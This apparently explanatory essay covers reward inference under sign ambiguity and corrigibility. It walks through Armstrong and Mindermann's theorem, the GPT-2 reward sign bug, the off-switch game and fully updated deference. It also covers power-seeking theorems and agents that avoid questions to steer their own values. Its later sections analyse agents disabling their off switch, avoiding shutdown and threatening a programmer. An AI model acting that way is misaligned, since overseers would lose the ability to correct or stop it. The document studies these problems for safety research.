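More varied evidence can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to learn, but a policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n unknowns. They prove that observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine every reward except for a constant added to all of them.

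### How quickly does the posterior sharpen?

How quickly evidence breaks the symmetry depends on which choices the agent sees. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent knows the size of every reward but none of the signs. In state 1, one action is worth +2 and the other −2, and both lead to state 2, where one action is worth +10 and the other −10. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. With γ = 0.9, its expected shortfall from the best policy is 10.5. Learning the signs in state 1 reduces the shortfall to 9.5, while learning the signs in state 2 reduces it to 1.

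The PAC-EIG method chooses the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal the most about where the agent's current policy is making serious mistakes. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the policy's shortfall is very likely to be small.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. The agent could stay in place or move in four directions, and 10% of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. In the two larger kinds of grid, each square's reward came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, so the prior was sign-symmetric. The agent started with no demonstrations and requested 150, one at a time. Each experiment covered 16 randomly generated instances. The demonstrator was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, and the agent knew the program's β. The results therefore measure how fast the agent learns when the likelihood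 is correct, which is the most favourable case.

On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting squares and β = 4, each demonstration was a single action. A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the squares the agent expects to visit had found a policy with no shortfall by step 50, when the agent had seen only half as many actions as there were squares. By then, the posterior probability of a shortfall of 0.1 or more was at most 10%. Two other methods reduced uncertainty about the rewards by about the same amount as each other, but they left the agent with a larger shortfall. An agent can thus learn what to do without learning the reward of every square.

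On 8 × 8 grids with β = 2, where the agent could start anywhere, methods based on information gain had a smaller advantage. They beat most earlier methods, but one earlier method, which queries the states with the highest plausible shortfall, roughly matched them.

The choice of question mattered most on a smaller grid with a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. The agent knew that three types of terrain carried penalties, but not how large the penalties were. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances. An earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict, learned nothing useful because it always asked about the jail. Every action there has the same result, so the demonstrator acts at random, and its behaviour is equally probable whatever the rewards are.

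Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations that PAC-EIG needs. For the 10 × 10 grids, the limit is about nine trillion, while the weighted version needed 50 in practice. They don't claim the limit is tight. The limit grows without bound as β approaches 0, the value at which the demonstrator's choices no longer depend on the reward.

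## What if behaviour could mean the opposite of what it seems?

Pressing the button counted as evidence for θ = +1 only because the agent assumed that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Without that assumption, the press could also come from someone who dislikes the result and reliably chooses what they dislike. That explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour, so watching the person for longer can't rule it out.

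### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this observation into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner. The planner is the rule, rational or not, by which the person turns R into behaviour. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the agent already knows the person's whole policy, to set aside the ordinary difficulties of learning.

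They define the negative of a planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

In other words, −p treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. If p picks the best action, −p picks the worst. Now give −p the reward function −R, and the two reversals offset each other:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues R with planner p therefore behaves exactly like one who pursues −R with planner −p.

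For a Boltzmann-rational person, negating the planner means changing the sign of β. Only the product βθ affects the person's choices, so negating both β and θ leaves those choices unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) excludes this reversal in competitive games by assuming that the players' temperature, which corresponds to 1/β, is positive.

Amin and Singh showed that watching an optimal agent in enough environments resolves much of the uncertainty about its reward function. Adding environments doesn't help here, because (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour in every environment.

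The reversed explanation can involve an ordinary mistake rather than a perverse person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

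### How much doubt about the planner costs

Let q be the agent's prior probability that the person chooses towards their reward, and 1 − q the probability that they choose away from it, with the same reliability β in both cases. As before, θ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Write a = 1/(1 + exp(−β)) for the probability that someone who chooses towards their reward presses when θ = +1, and b = 1 − a. The likelihoods of n presses in a row are

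P(n presses | θ = +1) = q aⁿ + (1 − q) bⁿ

P(n presses | θ = −1) = q bⁿ + (1 − q) aⁿ.

The expected value of pressing is the difference between these likelihoods divided by their sum. Since a/b = exp(β), this comes to

(2q − 1)(aⁿ − bⁿ)/(aⁿ + bⁿ) = (2q − 1) tanh(nβ/2).

The second factor is what the agent would learn if it were sure that the person chooses towards their reward. The first is the discount for doubting it. With β = 1, the expected values are:

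| q | 1 press | 3 presses | 10 presses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 | −0.72 | −0.80 | −0.8 |

At q = 0.5, the tie lasts for ever. At q = 0.9, the expected value never exceeds 0.8, so an agent facing a known penalty of 0.85 for pressing will never press, however often it sees someone else press. An agent with q = 1 would press after seeing three presses.

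Unreliable labels have a milder effect. If each label has a known 10% chance of being reversed, the value of one press also falls to 0.37, but the errors are independent and average out, so the expected value is above 0.99 after ten presses. Doubt about the planner doesn't average out, because it applies to all of a person's choices at once.

The agent also can't learn which kind of person it is watching. Averaged over the two values of θ, the probability of n presses is (aⁿ + bⁿ)/2 for both kinds, so the probability that the person chooses towards their reward stays at q. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* likewise points out that no data will ever change the relative probability of two scientific theories that make identical predictions. This hardly matters in science, because either theory will do for prediction, but an agent that has to act on R or −R needs to know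 which one is right.

What the agent already believes about the reward can help. If it starts with probability u that θ = +1, then after many presses that probability approaches

uq / (uq + (1 − u)(1 − q)).

When u and q are both 0.9, this is 0.988. When q = 0.5, it equals u, so an agent that started with a preference keeps it but learns nothing from the presses. The tie remains whatever behaviour the agent observes if the prior gives (p, R) and (−p, −R) the same probability for every p and R.

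### Can simplicity rule out the strange explanations?

Reversed planners are only one kind of strange explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They prove it using a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy π. They see this as an instance of David Hume's claim that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

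The natural response is Occam's razor. If absurd planners take longer to describe than sensible ones, a prior that favours short descriptions should reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and give three "degenerate" pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair:

| Pair | What it implies about the person | What an agent would do to help |
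|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | They want nothing and act this way regardless | Anything |
| (p_g, R_π) | They want only to take the actions they take | Take the same actions |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | They want to avoid the actions they take, and always fail | Take any other action |

Here p_π is the planner that always outputs π, and p_g is a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

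By Proposition 7, all three are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, where c is a constant. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The proposition assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express these conversions in at most c bits.

By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is compatible, its complexity and that of (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits, because converting one pair into the other takes only two negations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that including running time in the complexity measure doesn't solve the problem either. The planner p_π takes no longer to run than the policy, and they extend the argument to the two greedy pairs by letting planners read a reward function's code.

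They also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse, is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would need to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

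This argument is weaker than the propositions. The shortest program for a person's policy also has to reproduce all those biases. It might do so by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, and then the reasonable pair could be among the simplest. Physics has degenerate theories too, such as an empty initial state plus a law that lists everything that will happen, but physicists still look for simple laws. None of this affects Proposition 8, because its proof doesn't use the conjecture.

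### Does a simplicity prior restore the cancellation?

Proposition 8 allows a pair and its negative to differ in length by up to c bits, and even a small difference can matter. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit favours a pair that is d bits shorter than its negative by odds of 2ᵈ to 1. If these two are the only candidate explanations and fit the behaviour equally well, the expected value of pressing the button has magnitude (2ᵈ − 1)/(2ᵈ + 1) and the sign given by the shorter pair.

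| Gap in bits | Odds | Size of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | ⅓ |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.998 |

Ten bits is little more than one character of text, so two pairs can have "comparable complexity" while the agent is almost certain which is right.

The programming language determines which pair has the shorter description. If "maximise" is a built-in command and programmers write down rewards, the shorter description of a rational person is probably that they maximise R. In a language designed for engineers who minimise costs, the shorter description may be that they minimise −R. Both descriptions fit the person's behaviour, but an agent that takes the reward from the shorter one and maximises it will do what the person wants in the first language and the opposite in the second. A language that starts every description with a one-bit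 sign, like Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, would make the two descriptions exactly the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claims depend on the language used to measure complexity. You could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The difference between an object's complexity in one language and in another has a limit that is the same for all objects, but that limit can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages.

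Proposition 8 therefore shows that simplicity can't be relied on to pick the right sign, but it doesn't show that the expected values cancel. Most languages will have some gap, so an agent with a simplicity prior will usually have a preference. If that preference comes from the language instead of the person, it is arguably worse than a tie.

The degenerate pairs can also break the tie. Suppose the first two pairs in the table of degenerate pairs are equally long, the third is one bit longer, and no other pair has any weight. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the mean reward function is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × R_π − 0.2 × R_π = 0.2 × R_π. The agent then prefers to copy whatever the person does, including their mistakes.

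### How bad can the worst case be?

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on regret, the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the true reward function would have earned. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. They take the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that gets maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

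The proof pairs opposites again. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the opposite of R is 1 − R. For each R and each way of corrupting it, there is a corruption of 1 − R that produces the same signal. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns G over t steps under R, it earns t − G under 1 − R. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R, and m the least. The agent's two regrets are then

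M − G under R

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under 1 − R.

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

In the button example, an agent that presses with probability x has a regret of 1 − x if θ = +1 and x if θ = −1. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least ½, which it can achieve by tossing a coin. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which carries a reward. If the agent doesn't know which state that is, no strategy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

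The bound holds no matter how unlikely the bad reward function is. An agent that is 99.9% sure that θ = +1 will press. If it is wrong, its regret is 1, but its expected regret is only 0.001. So the bound can hold even for an agent that nearly always does the right thing. It matters most to a designer who cares about the worst case or has no probabilities to use.

### Assumptions that settle the sign

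Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent can infer people's preferences, but only with normative assumptions, which are beliefs about people's rewards or planners that it can't derive from observation alone. Even an assumption as weak as "people usually choose towards what they want" would be enough to settle the overall sign, because it puts q above ½. A strong version puts q close to 1.

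People seem to rely on assumptions like this too. We constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and our judgements often agree, even though we face the same ambiguity as the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. If so, a designer could try to find those priors and build them into the agent.

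They also cite evidence that these judgements vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. But these disagreements are about how to explain a choice or how rational it was, and they don't suggest that anyone thinks people generally work against their own goals. Human judgement may therefore be most reliable on the question the agent most needs to settle.

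A prior over planners could also come from the idea that apparent biases are efficient uses of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that deriving this prior would be very hard in practice, and that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

Particular choices remain ambiguous even after the overall sign of the reward function is settled. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of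 each other in this situation, yet Alice is acting rationally in both cases. Assuming that she is rational doesn't help unless you also know what she believes. Looking at her reasoning might help, but only if you can tell what its parts refer to.

Reversing the value of a single outcome can cause a disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) treat Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established and ask what happens when an agent's values are only nearly right. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the fourth, which makes two trains crash, a value of 1.0 instead of 0.0. An agent that maximises these values chooses the crash. The paper proves that when people regard no outcome as perfect, a test that allows an error in the value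 of even one outcome makes such a catastrophe possible. The theorem shows that harmful values can pass the test, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce them.

### Learning how people choose

Designers could also try to learn people's planners from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people. They started by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which rules out planners that behave arbitrarily in each new environment. But this isn't enough, because a person who minimises −R in every task still behaves exactly like one who maximises R.

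They tried to break the tie either by assuming that the person is close to optimal or by telling the agent the person's reward function in some of the tasks. To see why known rewards help, suppose the agent starts at q = 0.5 and knows that a second button is worth +1. If it sees the person press that button three times, q rises to 0.95 (with β = 1). If the person plans the same way for both buttons, the expected value of pressing the original one can now rise as high as 0.91 instead of staying at 0.

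Economists use known rewards in a similar way. Rawat and Rust note that behaviour alone doesn't identify both what people want and what they believe, but that researchers can sometimes treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Their example is the server in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators moved around randomly generated 14 × 14 grids. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner. The score was the reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the methods scored as follows:

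| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and reward together | 86.4% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and reward together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The gap between 86.4% and 2.6% shows how much the score depended on the assumption of near-optimality. The method that scored 2.6% did so for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which suggests that it learned almost nothing from them. Its low score isn't direct evidence of sign reversal, because a method that consistently learned −R should have scored well below zero.

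Flexible planners also did worse than an exact planning algorithm when the demonstrator was optimal. The exact algorithm scored 98.1%, while the two successful learning methods scored about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact algorithm, which assumed optimal behaviour, scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. All of the demonstrators were programs designed to do well, so the experiments show how much it helps to assume that demonstrators aim to do well when they do, but can't test whether people do.

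A bias can make behaviour more informative if the agent knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the agent learns nothing about those rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the agent can learn which one that is.

Recent work on inferring rewards still relies on assumptions about how people choose. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both assume a form of Boltzmann choice, which determines the sign of the inferred reward.

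*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption for people who are still learning what is good for them. If the agent knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choices eventually disappears, it can learn the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the other actions compare. Boltzmann choice allows stronger guarantees but, according to the paper, doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because the person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. Even the weaker assumption determines the sign of the reward, since the average shortfall would never disappear for someone who always chose against their reward.

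### A reversed sign at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a sign error that turned accurate feedback into the wrong behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in ways that people rated highly. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest.

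Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the training also included a penalty for straying from the original model's writing, and the bug reversed the sign of that penalty too. The result was natural language optimised for low ratings, which the paper calls "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

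The raters had followed their instructions, and their ratings correctly showed which texts were bad. The error was in the convention that determined whether the program maximized or minimized the scores. Checking the ratings would not have revealed it, and more accurate ratings would only have helped the model produce worse text.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the training.

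## Why ask or wait when every action is worth zero?

An agent with a symmetric prior still has a reason to find out more. The cancellation theorem covers only reward-ignoring policies. It implies that pressing the button and leaving it alone both have a value of 0, but it doesn't apply to asking someone about θ and then acting on the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone who knows θ will tell the agent whether it is +1 or −1. If the answer is +1, the agent presses the button and gets 1. Otherwise it leaves the button alone and gets 0. If the two answers are equally likely, this plan has an expected value of ½, while choosing either action without asking has an expected value of 0. The difference is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. The agent should be willing to give up any reward less than ½ for the answer.

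In general, an agent that chooses now gets the maximum of the averages, and an agent that learns the reward function first gets the average of the maxima:

choose now: maxₐ E[R(a)]

learn, then choose: E[maxₐ R(a)].

Learning R before acting is never worse than acting immediately, because the best action under any given R is at least as good as one picked in advance. The two options have equal expected value only if a single action is best under every candidate R, so that no answer could change the agent's choice.

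Under a sign-symmetric prior, the value of a full answer has a simple form. The best action under −R is the worst under R, and the two are equally probable, so E[max R] = −E[min R]. Therefore

E[max R] = ½ E[max R − min R].

A full answer is worth half the average gap between the best and worst actions. In the earlier example, where the rewards are either (3, −1, 0) or (−3, 1, 0), the gap is 4 either way, so a full answer is worth 2.

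Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, says that a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. That is true of an agent certain that every reward is 0, because its gap is 0. An agent that gives R and −R even odds is equally indifferent between actions, but it has a motive to learn.

The agent has this motive only if it values its future choices correctly. In Armstrong's thought experiment *Cake, or death!*, an agent has two equally probable utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which function is correct, without losing any utility. If it doesn't ask, it kills, because killing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking has only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up with a cake worth 1 or deaths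 worth 3, for an average of 2, so it should ask. But if it scores those future choices with its current probabilities, the cake counts for 0.5 and the deaths for 1.5. These average 1, which is less than the 1.5 from killing now, so it doesn't ask.

The value of information also gives the agent no reason to ask gently, since under a fully symmetric prior, threatening the programmer does not in itself lower expected reward. The agent has only practical reasons for restraint, such as the chance that a frightened programmer may give a less reliable answer.

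### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this reasoning to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
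- announce the action and wait, so that she can either let it proceed or switch it off.

A rational person lets the robot proceed only if U isn't negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that waiting is strictly best if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If U is +1 or −1 with equal probability, waiting is worth 0.5 and the other two options are worth 0. If U has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, waiting is worth

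E[max(U, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains by waiting and letting someone else decide. For a given σ, waiting has the greatest advantage over the next best option when the mean is 0, where the robot's prior gives it no basis for choosing what to do. The advantage shrinks as the mean moves away from 0 in either direction.

But as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. Suppose she judges rightly with probability r. Half the time U = +1 and she lets the robot proceed with probability r. The other half, U = −1 and she wrongly lets it proceed with probability 1 − r. Waiting is worth

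½r − ½(1 − r) = r − ½.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability r that she chooses in line with her reward is 0.73, and waiting is worth 0.23. If the robot thinks she is as likely to choose against her reward as in line with it, r averages ½ and waiting is worth nothing. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the same assumption as the argument for learning from people's behaviour, which is that people are more likely to choose in line with their reward than against it.

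If the robot already leans one way, with probability p that U = +1, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth r + p − 1. When p is at least ½, waiting beats acting exactly when r > p, which means that the person's judgement is more reliable than the robot's own best guess. For r = 0.8:

| Robot's probability that U = +1 | Acting | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
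| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. At p = 1, any chance of human error makes the robot bypass the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

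For Gaussian beliefs with mean μ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the advantage of waiting over the next best option as

Δ = σ² E[slope] − |μ| P(correction).

The slope is how fast the probability that the person lets the robot proceed rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. At μ = 0 the robot has no best guess to override, so the second term disappears. Waiting is the best option as long as a higher U makes the person even slightly more likely, on average, to let the robot proceed. If her decision were unrelated to U, the slope would be 0 and the robot would be indifferent.

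Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the robot should be in a version of the game where it gets a noisy observation of the person's preference. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the observation justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with a symmetric prior over a thousand plans would wait for approval, but it would have no basis for choosing which one to propose.

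### Uncertainty alone doesn't produce caution

The robot waits because it expects the person's decision to be informative. In the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) argues that people often credit the uncertainty itself with this effect, expecting an agent that is unsure of its utility function to act conservatively until it knows more. But if the agent doesn't expect any observation to change its beliefs, it maximises mean utility under its current beliefs, however uncertain it is. An agent that gives θ = +1 a probability of 0.51 and expects no further evidence will press the button at once, even if pressing is irreversible.

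He suggests thinking about expected information gain instead, which measures how far the agent expects its later beliefs to diverge from its current ones. At even odds, the agent's uncertainty about θ is always 1 bit. Its expected information gain is 1 bit if it is about to get a fully reliable answer, 0.16 bits if it is about to see one choice by a person with β = 1, and 0 if it will learn nothing.

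Evidence has value only if it could change what the agent does, so information gain is not the same as the value of information. Learning the size of the stakes but not their sign, for example, can supply a whole bit of information without giving the agent a reason to act differently.

According to michaelcohen, expected information gain also falls to 0 as the agent carries on, so any caution it produces is temporary. The agent needs a good grasp of its true utility function by the time that caution ends. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, replied that the agent doesn't have to find the best policy. A household robot can do a good job without finding the ideal cleaning schedule.

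### When the agent no longer needs to ask

An agent that learns about θ by watching a person can quickly stop deferring to her. Suppose she has β = 1, so her judgement is right 73% of the time, and each of her decisions is an independent judgement. Before the agent has seen any of her decisions, its best option is to wait for one. After she presses the button once, the agent's own probability that θ = +1 is also 0.73, so acting and waiting have equal expected value. After she presses it twice, the probability is 0.88. Acting is then worth 0.76 and waiting 0.61, so the agent does better to act on what it has learned from her than to wait for her next decision.

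The essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, a research group at Berkeley. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, leads CHAI. The broader setting is called an "assistance game". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know them at first, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

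The MIRI essay accepts that an agent could have a reason to let people shut it down if they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it can usually do better by observing them to learn the goal and then pursuing it directly. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Suppose the person's decision is right with probability 0.8, but the agent could disable the switch, study her for a month, and then be right with probability 0.95. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.3, and disabling the switch is worth 0.45.

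In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Milli and colleagues' related finding that, when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

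Designers can't easily solve this by preventing the agent from learning. The agent defers because it believes people's decisions reflect the true goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour is uninformative, it has no reason to defer. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it averages over the reward functions it still considers possible and acts on the mean as though that were its known goal.

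Shah doesn't find this objection very compelling. He thinks maximising expected utility is fine if the agent's prior includes the true utility function and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, even though the agent would stop us from shutting it down. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown. He has doubts about the two conditions, because it is hard to guarantee that the prior gives the true utility function a meaningful probability, and because the designer chooses the likelihood, which is not a fact about the world.

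The MIRI essay also says that a good enough prior would solve the problem, but it predicts that any prior we can currently write down would lead the agent to the wrong goal even after it has seen all the evidence. So the two sides largely agree on where the danger lies. In the clearest case, the likelihood has the wrong sign, and the agent becomes more confident in −R with every observation. It would treat an attempt to stop it as a sign that it was doing well, so the off switch would fail when people most needed it.

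A designer could also try to make the agent accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* mentions Thornley's proposal to give agents incomplete preferences that favour neither longer nor shorter runs.

### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn its goal later also has a reason to avoid limiting the choices it will have then. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures the freedom a state provides by its average optimal value, the best value the agent can achieve from that state, averaged over reward functions. This is again an average of maxima, with each maximum taken over whole policies.

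Suppose the agent can settle in any of n final states, whose rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and that it will learn the rewards before it chooses. If they were uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that all n fell below x would be xⁿ, so the best would average n/(n + 1). Stretching the range to run from −1 to 1 gives

2n/(n + 1) − 1 = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Options still open | Value if the agent learns the rewards first | Value if it never learns them |
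|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0 |

The second option is worth more than all the options from the eleventh to the hundredth combined. But none of these options is worth anything to an agent that never learns the rewards, because its policy doesn't depend on the rewards, as in Alexander and Hutter's Corollary 16.

The agent also has to know how to use its options. In the paper's example, there are five final states, and two are almost impossible to find because only one action in an astronomically large number leads to each. On the scale from −1 to 1, an agent that moves at random averages 0, one that can reach the three easy states averages 0.5, and one that can reach all five averages 0.67.

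The paper's main theorems concern a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent knows its reward function but we don't. They compare reward functions by rearranging which states get which rewards. If one set of final states contains a copy of another plus some extra states, then every reward function that favours the smaller set has a rearrangement that favours the larger. At least half of the rearrangements therefore favour the larger set. Shutdown is often a single final state with many alternatives, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

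An agent that doesn't yet know its reward function can have a stronger incentive to keep its options open than one that does. In another of the paper's examples, a detour leads to three final states and a direct route leads to only two of them. An agent that knows its rewards needs the detour only if the third state is the best, which has probability 1/3. If the extra steps carry no penalty, an agent that will learn its rewards after choosing a route always prefers the detour, which is worth 0.5 compared with 0.33 for the direct route. This supports the claim that an agent with an unknown goal should prepare for many goals, and the argument doesn't rely on infinite value.

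These results don't establish how trained systems behave. The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained systems rarely act optimally and often see only part of their surroundings. According to the paper, its main conclusions should carry over, but they don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The claims about "most" reward functions also count every rearrangement equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. A trained system also may not be maximising a reward function.

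### Steering what it learns

Learning first is guaranteed to be at least as good as choosing now only if the agent's actions can't influence what it concludes. In a second version of *Cake, or death!*, the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", but it updates its values only when it hears the answer. It avoids asking because it would then bake one cake, worth 1, instead of killing three people, which it values at 1.5. If baking cakes had been easier than killing people, it would have been eager to ask.

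Armstrong's remedy requires the expected probability of each utility function to stay the same whatever the agent does, a condition similar to Everitt and Hutter's for preventing wireheading. An agent that meets this requirement takes the predicted answer into account immediately, so it gains nothing by not asking.

But this requirement isn't strict enough. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong considers an agent that can make either three of one product or one of the other, and learns which is which before acting. A reliable source can tell it that the right goal is the harder one. The agent gets 1 if it listens and makes one of the hard product, but expects 1.5 if it doesn't listen and makes three of the easy one. It therefore prefers not to listen, even though each goal has a probability of 0.5 whether or not it listens. To prevent this, the requirement has to hold given any other fact, such as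 "cake is easy".

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties of learning processes. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

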